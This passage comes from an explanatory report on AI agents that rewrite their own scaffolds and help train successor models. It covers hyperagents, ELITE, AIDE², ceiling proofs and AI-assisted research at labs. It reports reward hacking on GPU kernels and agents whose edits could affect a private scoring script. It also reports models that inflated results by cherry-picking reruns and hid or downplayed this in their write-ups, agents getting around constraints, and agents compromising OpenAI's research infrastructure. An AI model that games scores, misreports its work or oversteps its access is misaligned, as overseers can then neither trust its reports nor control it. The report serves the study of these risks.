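The test used a new task, grading solutions to mathematics problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The agent sees a problem, a proposed solution, reference solutions and grading guidelines, and must give the same grade as a human expert. The researchers took one hyperagent from each of the five earlier runs on papers and robots, choosing those whose descendants had improved quickly. They then separated each hyperagent's two parts and ran each combination for 50 rounds.

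| Parts taken from the earlier runs | Median imp@50 | Individual runs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 |

This is the most direct test so far of whether a self-improving system became better at making improvements. The evolved meta agents had never worked on mathematics grading, but all five did far better than the original meta agent when starting from the same original task agent. Evolved task agents without an evolved meta agent helped much less reliably, with one run reaching 0.56 and the other four gaining 0.19 or less. The system had therefore learned something about editing agents that was useful outside the original tasks. Agents from the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine, tested in the same way,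 had a median imp@50 of 0.0.

As before, the size of the gain calls for caution because the first task agent scored 0.0 due to its output format. A meta agent that reliably fixes the format gets a large part of the available improvement at once. A competent starting point gives a better idea of what the system can add. When Zhang and colleagues gave an evolved meta agent an existing hand-made grader to work on and let it continue for 200 rounds, accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 0.561 to 0.601.

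The advantage of the evolved meta agents also shrank with time. In another experiment, hyperagents could keep editing themselves for 200 rounds on a mathematics grading task. Those from the earlier runs reached 0.640 and those starting from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant.

These results don't show whether skill at improving compounds. The imp@50 test compares the original meta agent with one later version from each run, and two points can't show whether gains in that skill were speeding up or levelling off. Measuring imp@50 for meta agents from several stages of the same run could show this. The starting task agent would have to produce valid output, and every meta agent would need the same computing budget.

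### What hyperagents cannot change

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they kept the language models frozen and used the same tasks and evaluation method throughout. In the main experiments, they also fixed the rule for choosing parents. The results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement, and progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds, perhaps because the tasks never changed. Rounds are also an imperfect measure of effort, since an evolved agent may call its model more often per round than the first agent did.

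The fixed rule for choosing parents is simple enough to work through. For an agent with score $\alpha_i$ and $n_i$ working children, the weight is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha_i - \alpha_{\text{mid}})}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n_i}$$

where $\alpha_{\text{mid}}$ is the average score of the best three agents. The chance of selection is the agent's share of the total weight. Suppose the archive holds three agents:

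| Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 | 0.146 | 22% |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0.250 | 38% |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.269 | 40% |

The weakest agent is the most likely parent here because the search has not tried it yet.

In a preliminary trial, the agents could rewrite this rule too, starting from purely random selection. In every run they soon arrived at variants of a standard statistical method that adds a bonus for rarely tried options. The median score over both kinds of task was 0.491 with the agents' own rules, compared with 0.428 for random selection and 0.532 for the hand-made rule. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the trial provides no evidence that the hand-made rule limited the system's performance.

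### Editing agents without running them on tasks

Testing every child is expensive and ties evolution to the tasks in the test. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) presents ELITE, a method that evolves agents without running the children on tasks. Each round starts from one parent.

1. A language model studies the parent's code and proposes seven specific improvements.
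2. The system implements each proposal separately in a fresh copy of the parent.
3. Automatic checks remove copies that don't run or that break basic rules, such as limits on which files an edit may change.
4. The model compares the remaining copies and decides which changes work well together and which conflict or overlap.
5. It writes a compatible set of changes into a new copy of the parent, which becomes the next agent if it passes stricter checks. Otherwise the parent stays.

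The checks confirm that the agent's code works, but the loop does not measure whether the agent has become better at programming. The researchers measured that afterwards by comparing ELITE with the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines, using the same starting agent and the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The scores are averages over three runs.

| | SWE-bench Pro sample | SWE-bench Verified sample | Polyglot sample | Hours per run | Cost |
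|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | | |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43.2 | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 15.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 4.9 | $8 |

The first column favours the two Gödel machines, because they evolved on the same 60 tasks that produced their final scores. On the other two benchmarks, which none of the systems had used, the Darwin Gödel Machine lost its entire 27-point gain, while ELITE kept part of its own. This result suggests that the two machines had largely adapted to their test. Zhang and Hu's original experiments showed better transfer, so transfer may depend on the model, the tasks and how much room the starting agent leaves for general improvements.

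Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, reports similar problems from its own work, including self-modifications that "pass benchmarks but fail in deployment" and agents that find ways around their constraints.

ELITE still needs some kind of acceptance test. Without the automatic checks, its average over the three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%. Another variant, run only once, tested the seven copies on 30 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks and kept the best one instead of combining them. It scored 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro but did worse than ELITE on the other two benchmarks.

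Ren and colleagues also followed one run in detail, in which the system accepted five new agents over ten rounds. The first raised the number of solved SWE-bench Pro tasks from 36 to 49 out of 60, and the other four together raised it to 52, with two setbacks along the way. The 100% limit on scores doesn't fully explain the slowdown, because the odds of solving a task also rose more slowly. They nearly tripled with the first new agent and grew by less than 50% over the next four. This is the pattern of accumulation, although it comes from one run on 60 tasks.

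In another run, most of the gain came after the first accepted agent. This run used a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, and an established scaffold that already solved 71.7% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks. The first accepted agent reached 73.3%, the third 80.0% and the sixth 83.3%. A well-designed scaffold probably has fewer obvious faults to fix at first, so early progress may depend as much on the quality of the starting agent as on the method that improves it.

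## How far rewriting can go around a frozen model

Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds, such as those in ELITE and Hyperagents, often improve quickly at first and then more slowly. The language model in these systems never changes, so it may be the limit. But a search can also stall because its test is too coarse or because it has used up the easy edits. In those cases, a better scaffold could still get more out of the same model.

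### AIDE²: rewriting a research agent

In September 2026 the company Weco AI reported a longer search of this kind, on agents that do AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, AIDE², which has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives working code and a metric, such as a program that trains a classifier and the classifier's accuracy. It edits the code, runs it, reads the score and tries again until it has spent a fixed dollar budget, then submits one solution. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's own code.

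The research agent sees a public score on each task while it works. Its final solution then receives a private score on data the agent has not seen, and the agent's grade is the average of its private scores over all the tasks. A rewrite replaces the current agent only if its grade is higher. About a quarter of the rewrites that failed this test had beaten the current agent on the public score.

The tasks covered machine learning, heuristics for contest-style optimisation problems, and the scaffolds of other agents. Every research agent ran on Gemini 3 Flash with the same budget, so a higher grade meant better use of that budget. The main run took eight days. Of 99 proposals, seven raised the grade (at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85), taking it from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two further runs produced only two and four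 accepted rewrites.

Selection on noisy grades favours lucky agents, as with the Darwin Gödel Machine, so four benchmarks not used for selection give better evidence. ALE-Bench uses optimisation problems from programming contests, and MLE-Bench uses machine-learning competitions. In WeatherBench 2, the agent's task is to improve the core of a physics-based weather model, which is unlike any of the selection tasks. FML-Bench uses real research code. The table gives means and standard errors.

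| Agent | ALE-Bench (rating) | MLE-Bench (percentile) | WeatherBench 2 (gain in skill) | FML-Bench (improvement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0% ± 0.9 |
| Agent from step 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7% ± 1.2 |
| Agent from step 85 | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9% ± 1.1 |
| Human-built agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6% ± 1.0 |

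The final agent's gains over the starting agent clearly transfer, but its comparison with the human-built agent is mixed. It is well ahead on ALE-Bench, where the human-built agent did no better than the starting agent. On MLE-Bench its lead is about one standard error, and on FML-Bench the two are level. Most of the transferable gain came by step 47, since only ALE-Bench improved noticeably between then and step 85.

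The starting agent always worked on its best solution so far and put its whole history into every prompt. The final agent divides its attempts among five strategies, from conservative edits to complete rewrites, and every five steps it continues the best solution under a different strategy. It also reads a short summary instead of the full history, which by the end of a run cut prompts to about a fiftieth of their former length on two of the benchmarks. Shorter prompts can allow more attempts on a fixed budget.

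One edit affected the acceptance test. The private scoring script for one task crashed on all its test cases whenever one failed, and the final agent's code contains a patch that prevents this. The repair was legitimate, but it could raise the grade without making the agent better at research. It also means that the agents could affect the private scoring to some extent.

Reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure, became less common during the run. Srikanth and colleagues tested this on kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The agents saw only how fast each kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then put the kernels into real training runs and counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel crashed or its apparent speed-up shrank by more than half. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% at step 47 and 32%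 at step 85, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. There were only 38 cases, so the count fell from 21 to 12, and the final agent had three fewer than the human-built one. The measure also counts kernels that fail to carry over for reasons other than reward hacking. Still, the grade did not directly reward a reduction in hacking, and a search that selects on scores could easily have led to an increase.

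### Is the improved agent a better improver?

Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive because each accepted rewrite becomes the code that the next round edits. But the main run fails the strict test of recursion, because the human-built agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, did all the rewriting and stayed the same while the research agent improved.

The team therefore ran what it calls an ignition test. It restarted the outer loop from the step-47 agent and ran it for 50 steps, three times with that agent as the rewriter and three times with the human-built one. Only the rewriter differed. If the runs with the step-47 agent had gone better, that would have shown that using it as the rewriter sped up later progress.

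The average final grades were 0.780 for the evolved rewriter and 0.782 for the human-built one. The evolved rewriter's average levelled off after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built one, and this may be a real advantage. Srikanth and colleagues consider the test inconclusive because each side had only three runs and final grades varied between runs. The same research agent gets different results each time it attempts a task, and a worse agent can replace a better one because of a lucky grade. All later rewrites then build on the worse agent. A decisive comparison would need many more runs, with outside tests of every final agent, which the team considers prohibitively expensive.

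The grades may also be near a ceiling. The two averages and the main run's final grade of 0.778 all lie within 0.004 of one another. If about 0.78 is the most this model can score on these tasks with this budget, a better rewriter could only reach that score sooner, and final grades would not show the difference. A more informative test would compare how much of the budget each rewriter uses to reach a given grade, on tasks that leave more room for improvement. Hyperagents' transfer test gave a clearer result, but it compared the evolved editors with an editor given a one-line instruction, an easier baseline than the product of two years of engineering.

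### Why gains shrink below a ceiling

In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) give a general reason to expect gains to level off. By their criterion, when an agent repeatedly revises its own work, the gains must shrink unless the set of changes it can make keeps growing.

The proof is short. Let $V_0$ be the quality of the first draft, $\eta_t$ the average gain in round $t$, and $B$ the highest quality that any reachable draft can have. Quality after $T$ rounds is the starting quality plus all the gains, and it can't exceed $B$, so

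$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t \le B - V_0$$

This is true for every $T$, so if the gains are positive, they must shrink to zero. If infinitely many of them were larger than some fixed positive amount, their sum would eventually pass $B - V_0$. For example, a program that starts at 0.6 on a scale that ends at 1 can gain 0.01 or more in at most 40 rounds.

The algebra uses only the bound on quality. The set of reachable changes matters through the value of $B$, because a larger set may contain better drafts. The result also doesn't determine how quickly quality improves. Starting from 0.6, gains of 0.001, 0.002, 0.004 and so on could double every round for eight rounds before the bound prevented another doubling. A bounded system can therefore speed up for a while, and during that time it would look just like an unbounded one.

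Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues show that in the opposite case, where every round gains at least some fixed amount $c > 0$, quality eventually passes any bound. In a third case, gains shrink to zero but their sum still has no limit, as in Yampolskiy's series. A system that gains a constant amount each round has no ceiling, but its growth is only linear, so its proportional growth rate falls.

### The ceiling of a frozen model

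To apply the criterion to agents, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues separate the model's weights $W$ from the scaffold $C$ and make two assumptions:

1. Rewriting $C$ can enlarge the set of reachable changes while $W$ stays the same.
2. There is a best quality $V^*(W)$ that no scaffold the model could construct will exceed.

Their example for the first assumption is an agent stuck on a test that fails unpredictably. The agent writes a small script to isolate the fault and keeps the script for later rounds. It can then check patches that it couldn't check before, although its weights haven't changed.

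If both assumptions hold, new scaffolds can repeatedly improve an agent's performance after it has plateaued, but never above $V^*(W)$ unless the model changes. Progress with a frozen model must therefore end somewhere, but it need not be slow or steady until then. Under their safety frameworks, the leading AI companies already test models with good scaffolds, but they mostly schedule new tests after training. An agent that rewrites its scaffold between two assessments may therefore become more capable without triggering another.

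Nobody has measured either assumption, but AIDE² gives some idea how much a scaffold can add. With $20 per run on ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 with the final scaffold, while the stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 with the starting one. The starting scaffold was at a disadvantage because 48 of its runs ended early when their prompts outgrew the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). On MLE-Bench, Fable 5 did about equally well with either scaffold. So rewriting the scaffold can help more than using a better model on some kinds of work, and barely help on others.

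The second assumption is not very informative, because any model scored on a scale that ends at 1 has some ceiling of at most 1. It would be more useful to know how far below 1 the ceiling lies, but finding that out directly would mean trying every scaffold the model could write. The assumption also fails for a scaffold that can retrain the model, as Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge.

The same paper also proves that, on any one task, picking the best of several frozen agents' answers reaches the best single agent's ceiling and no higher. A group can still solve more tasks than any of its members. If one agent solves only the first of two tasks and another solves only the second, picking the better answer each time solves both, provided there is a reliable way to recognise it.

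Without one, the agents can vote, but a simple majority is right only on tasks that fewer than half of them fail. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues checked this on 55 programming tasks with 30 agents, which were repeated runs of two Claude models with three kinds of feedback. At least half the agents failed each of 23 tasks, and there was at least one task that none of them solved. Copies of related models tend to fail the same tasks, so adding more of them helps less than adding independent agents would. A mix of models from different companies might do better, but the experiment did not test one.

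### Levelling off in practice

Those 55 tasks come from SWE-bench Lite. An agent had four rounds to fix each problem. Between rounds it received nothing, its previous patch, or that patch and a list of the tests that still failed. The experiment ran each task five times for every combination of the two models and three feedback conditions, for a total of 1,650 runs.

| Model | Gain in round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
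|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.097 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.156 | 0.068 | 0.029 |

The figures are average gains in the best score so far, where 1 means that all tests pass. The gains shrink, as the criterion predicts for a bounded score, but they would shrink even if the set of reachable changes were not fixed, because already solved tasks count as zero gain and the unsolved ones are harder. The program also stopped working on a task once it passed, so nobody knows what further rounds would have done.

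Counting only tasks that could still improve removes the zeros. In the runs where the agent saw its failed tests, Sonnet improved 42% of the remaining cases in the second round, 36% in the third and 22% in the fourth. Haiku improved 16%, 7% and 9%. Sonnet's rate still declines, but the cases left in each round are the ones earlier rounds failed to solve.

The choice of model made the largest difference. Haiku solved 44% to 49% of the tasks and Sonnet 85% to 89%, where a task counted as solved if at least 60% of its tests passed. The kind of feedback had no detectable effect, but the experiment had only an 11% chance of detecting an effect of the size it observed.

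The second dataset covers 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company. In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit (a saved set of changes), the number of lines changed per commit fell as the session went on. On average, each commit changed about 77% as many lines as the one before.

Programmers at the same company worked in much the same way before they had AI tools, with a corresponding figure of 86% in 9,395 sessions from 2021 and 2022. People tend to make large changes first and then polish, which would explain both figures without any limit on what the programmer or the model could achieve. The number of changed lines is also a poor measure of progress, since a one-line correction can matter more than a new module. The AI-assisted sessions show that changes get smaller over time, but they offer little evidence about why.

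Training a model to revise over many rounds might delay the levelling off. *AREX-2* (Liu, 2026) reports that an agent trained on many-round improvements to machine-learning and programming tasks keeps improving as it is given more rounds. The training changed the model's weights, so this result isn't evidence against a frozen model's ceiling.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose, but have not run, an experiment that changes only the scaffold around a fixed model. With the first scaffold, the agent would have no tools. With the second it could run tests, and with the third it could also search the code. The fourth would let it write new tools during a run and keep them for later rounds. The agent would work on the same tasks for the same number of rounds with each scaffold, continuing even after it succeeds.

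The experiment would record the gain per round and the coverage, the share of tasks that at least one of $k$ attempts solves, as a stand-in for the set of reachable changes. If a better scaffold raises the average score but leaves coverage flat even for large $k$, it finds the same solutions more reliably. If coverage rises, the scaffold has probably brought new solutions within reach. The hypothesis predicts that each of the first three scaffolds will reach a plateau, which will be higher for scaffolds that add new reach. It also predicts that only the fourth can raise its own plateau during a run. The hypothesis would fail if coverage were the same for all four, or if every scaffold levelled off just as human programmers do.

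AIDE² comes close to this design but measures scores, not coverage. Its weather results suggest why the difference matters. Both evolved agents found the same kind of improvement in all three of their runs, while the starting agent found a comparable one in at most one of three. If the starting agent did find one, it was already capable of solving the problem this way, and the rewriting made that success reliable.

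### Work without a maximum score

The strongest objection to the criterion is that open-ended work has no maximum score. A scientist can always make another discovery, and the proof doesn't apply to a quantity without a bound. Even where a maximum exists, it may result from the choice of scale. For example, an agent's success rate can't pass 100%, but the same performance measured as odds of success has no upper limit.

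*SoL-Pi* (Han, 2026) describes an automated search that rewrote a coding agent's scaffold. The agent solved about as many tasks as before, but running it cost about a third less, so it solved about 50% more tasks per dollar. With a frozen model at fixed prices, tasks per dollar cannot rise indefinitely, because every task needs at least one call to the model.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues accept that their proof needs a bounded score. They still expect progress to level off without one, for three reasons: an agent that works against a fixed set of tests will eventually overfit them, useful edits get harder to find, and agents learn to exploit the measure. They present these as arguments, not theorems, and admit that exploiting the measure corrupts the measurement without limiting ability. The growing difficulty of finding useful edits is the most important reason, but it is the same effect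 as Jones's $\beta$, and one would need to measure whether ideas get harder to find faster than the agent gets better at finding them.

One response to the first reason is to change the tests as the agent improves. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that progress slows or stalls once an agent has learned everything a fixed test can measure. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, therefore let the evaluator evolve too. In each stage of the search, one fixed AI reviewer judges the agents' code alongside the ordinary tests, while rival reviewers develop. A rival replaces that reviewer at the end of the stage only if it does better on a fixed set of code changes that people have already accepted or rejected. After a replacement, the system deletes the scores that depended on the old reviewer.

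On the programming benchmark DeepSWE, a search with a fixed evaluator stopped finding better agents partway through, while a search with evolving reviewers kept finding them. Using GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting, the agent from the first search solved 75.0% of the reserved tasks and the agent from the second solved 82.1%. The reported scores for both agents are all multiples of 1/28, so the test may have had as few as 28 tasks, and the gap may be only two tasks. If the difference is real, the first search stalled below what the same frozen model could do, which makes a plateau weak evidence that a system has reached the limit of its model.

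Changing the evaluator makes progress harder to measure. No test of quality exists for scientific papers, so the evolving reviewer was the only source of scores, and its scores from different stages can't be compared. To find out whether the writers had improved, Iacob and colleagues had to return to a fixed panel of AI reviewers, whose acceptance rate rose from 21.8% to 40.5%.

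## AI systems that help design their successors

A frozen model limits what the scaffold around it can do. AI companies raise that limit by training new models, and each model now helps build the next. This loop can change every part of a system, including the weights. It is much slower than a loop that edits a scaffold, and its effects are harder to measure because it involves a whole company.

### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

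In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, Gemini models propose changes to a program. An automatic test scores each new version, and the better versions become starting points for further changes. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) applied the system to part of the software that trains Gemini itself.

Training a large model consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which a chip does in smaller tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices, so engineers had written a rule for choosing it. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule, scoring each candidate by its running time on half of a collection of real matrix shapes. The other half served as a check. The new rule made the multiplication kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

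These two figures imply how much of the training time this kernel took up. If its share was $p$, a 23% speed-up saves

$$p\left(1 - \frac{1}{1.23}\right) \approx 0.187\,p$$

of the total. Setting this equal to 0.01 gives $p \approx 0.053$, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5%.

A 1% saving shortens a three-month training run by about one day, which does little to speed up the next turn of the loop. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and said the loop takes months. The saving in labour was much larger, since the search took days and engineers would have needed several months. AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, adding capacity without new hardware.

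### One generation, from idea to successor

By 2026, language models were taking part in nearly every stage of AI research. The research group Epoch AI divides this research into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate), and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) uses them to sort what the company's agents do. Suppose a company wants its next model to learn more from its own failed attempts at programming problems.

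1. People decide that the idea is worth trying and how much computing to spend on it. High-level planning is still a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents write.
2. An agent reads earlier work and proposes several versions of the training method. A researcher chooses among them.
3. Agents write the training code, the kernels that make it run fast, and the pipeline that collects and filters failed attempts. People or other models review the code. At Google, AI generated 75% of new code in April 2026, subject to engineers' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).
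4. Agents start small training runs, watch for crashes and repair what breaks.
5. Agents compare the results with those of the old method. People judge whether to trust the comparison and whether the method will still work at full size.
6. The team reports its findings, and people decide whether the method goes into the main training run. They also decide whether that run should continue and whether to release the finished model.
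7. The new model takes over the agents' work, and the next generation begins.

Chen and colleagues distinguish a human in the loop, who reviews each change, from a human on the loop, who audits outcomes and controls deployment while routine checking relies on an automatic signal. At the company in this example, people are moving from the first role to the second in step 3, but they still make the main decisions in steps 1, 5 and 6.

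People can also stop the loop. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training and restored it under tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to deploy. But slowing one project doesn't necessarily slow the company. New restrictions in August cut the computing power used for OpenAI's Astra-class models by 59%, but within a week other models were using about 85% of the freed capacity.

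Such a generation combines all three routes to self-improvement. The successor often has more capacity, and faster kernels let the same chips train a larger model. The new way of learning from failures changes the learning algorithm. Agents also rewrite the program when they edit their own scaffolds and the code that trains models and runs experiments. No model does all of this to itself, so the "self" here is the company, including its models, staff and computers. The loop is recursive in the strict sense to the extent that the new model helps produce the next one, though it might not speed anything up.

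### How much of the work the agents do

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. This measures effort, and an agent can spend hours on a dead end, so success rates are more useful. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March.

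The success rate depended heavily on the type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. If a project needed one task of each kind and the outcomes were independent, agents would complete both unaided only about 20% of the time. However, people can step in, and in the first half of 2026 they did so at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

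Usage is growing faster than success. The median OpenAI researcher used just over $600 of AI a day at list prices in August and $2,400 by the November report. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Claude's share of the code that Anthropic merges rose from a few per cent in early 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. By then, a typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that they produced about four times as much with the company's best model as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that by September Claude was leading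 26% of the company's model research and development, meaning that it completed most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision.

Anthropic also asks each new model to make the same program, which trains a small AI model, run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The test leaves a lot of room for improvement, so these results don't imply that a real training run would become 52 times faster, but the comparison between models is fair because the task stayed the same.

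Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had chosen badly and gone off on a detour, and asked models to suggest the next step instead. A judge model, given the session's outcome, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the human's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other cases, where the human's next move was already strong, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

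Outsiders can check little of this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR examined Anthropic's internal evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Inventing a training method

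Most of these figures concern tasks that somebody else has defined. A system that designs its successor must also come up with ideas, and Epoch AI built a test of this ability. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), two models, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each received 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong existing training method to beat. The target was the improvement that human researchers had achieved with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

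Sol initially appeared to achieve 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method slowed training considerably, and its share fell to 15% when the methods were compared at similar running times. The method also seemed to copy earlier techniques. Owen (2026) puts Fable 5's share at 2% in the full report, which has the same title.

Both models had inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping those that scored best by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its reruns at all. People therefore had to check everything, which uses up some of the time that automation should save.

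Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the best score with a partial reimplementation of SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried the technique and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result, even though both had tried the right idea. The test covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have done.

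Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research that can't be judged by a single score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when a model's data has changed. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional GPU time for each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference, scoring them from 1 to 6.

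They gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The agents had reviewed the literature, repaired their computing environments and run hundreds of experiments without help, and some of their first hypotheses resembled the researchers' own. But they dropped good ideas after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

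The agents also made poor use of criticism. Over 15 rounds of revision, an AI reviewer never accepted either paper, and the agents responded by adding caveats rather than starting again. A reliable AI reviewer would be an acceptance test for research and, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, could help to train better research agents. But both papers were bad, so it is unclear whether this reviewer recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper.

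The sample was only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own answers in mind. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in much the same ways. These models were no longer the newest by late 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models are getting better at work relevant to AI research and harder to measure.

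In an experiment at Anthropic, Claude agents worked on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Two researchers had first spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of $18,000. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

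Both tasks had a numerical score, so having one doesn't fully explain the difference. The tasks also set different standards. Anthropic's agents competed with a week of work by two people, while the agents on Epoch AI's task had to match an invention good enough to publish. Success at the first kind of task may not carry over to the second.

How much this matters depends on how AI progress happens. Anthropic argues that new paradigms arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, work that suits current agents well. Kirgis and colleagues say nobody knows how much of the leading companies' work is of this kind. OpenAI gave one example that supports Anthropic's view in July, when it advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. However, helping to train a smaller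 model is easier than designing a better one.

### Why faster coding need not mean much faster progress

During 2026, OpenAI's researchers wrote code faster and ran more experiments. But OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up by less than these gains suggest, because research has many other possible bottlenecks.

AI can write all the code without making progress much faster. In a hypothetical example, a research project takes 100 days, and AI then makes writing code ten times as fast.

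| Days spent on | Before | With faster coding | With faster coding and twice the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Reviewing code | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Waiting for experiments and training | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Choosing experiments and interpreting results | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Total | 100 | 82 | 92 |

The project speeds up by a factor of 1.22, or 1.09 if the extra code doubles the time spent on review. This is Amdahl's law, and it also explains why AlphaEvolve's 23% became 1%. If a fraction $p$ of the work becomes $s$ times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

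$$\frac{1}{1 - p + p/s}$$

With $p = 0.2$, this can never exceed 1.25, however large $s$ gets. Anthropic has already found that human code review has become a bottleneck. Agents can also help with the other rows, by reviewing code or choosing better experiments, but how long a training run takes depends on the supply of computing power.

Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of errors at Anthropic. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they did not bring the next model four years closer, because no one would have spent that long on them.

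In a November interview, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, credited recursive self-improvement with much of the lab's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists build later models, which is close to the "prosaic" sense and far from the idea of an autonomous successor.

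AI can make a major contribution without accelerating progress. If ideas get harder to find, as in Jones's model, a company may need the extra effort AI supplies just to keep improving at the same rate. The lab's faster release schedule that the article mentions doesn't show that progress has accelerated, because the lab could be releasing three models in the time it used to release one, with each a third as large an improvement.

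Even a carefully measured trend wouldn't show what would have happened without AI, especially while computing power is also growing. A company could learn more by giving an older model to randomly chosen research teams, keeping computing budgets equal across all teams, and comparing how much each team's work improved the next model.

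## Estimates of the returns to AI research and the limits of compute

Better AI supplies more research labour, but each further improvement takes more labour to find. Whether progress accelerates depends on which effect is stronger, and economists have tried to estimate this from records of how human researchers improved software. They usually study a demanding case where the stock of chips stays fixed and all progress comes from software, meaning algorithms, training data, scaffolds and everything else apart from hardware. If progress kept accelerating under those conditions, the result would be a **software intelligence explosion**.

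### The argument from past progress

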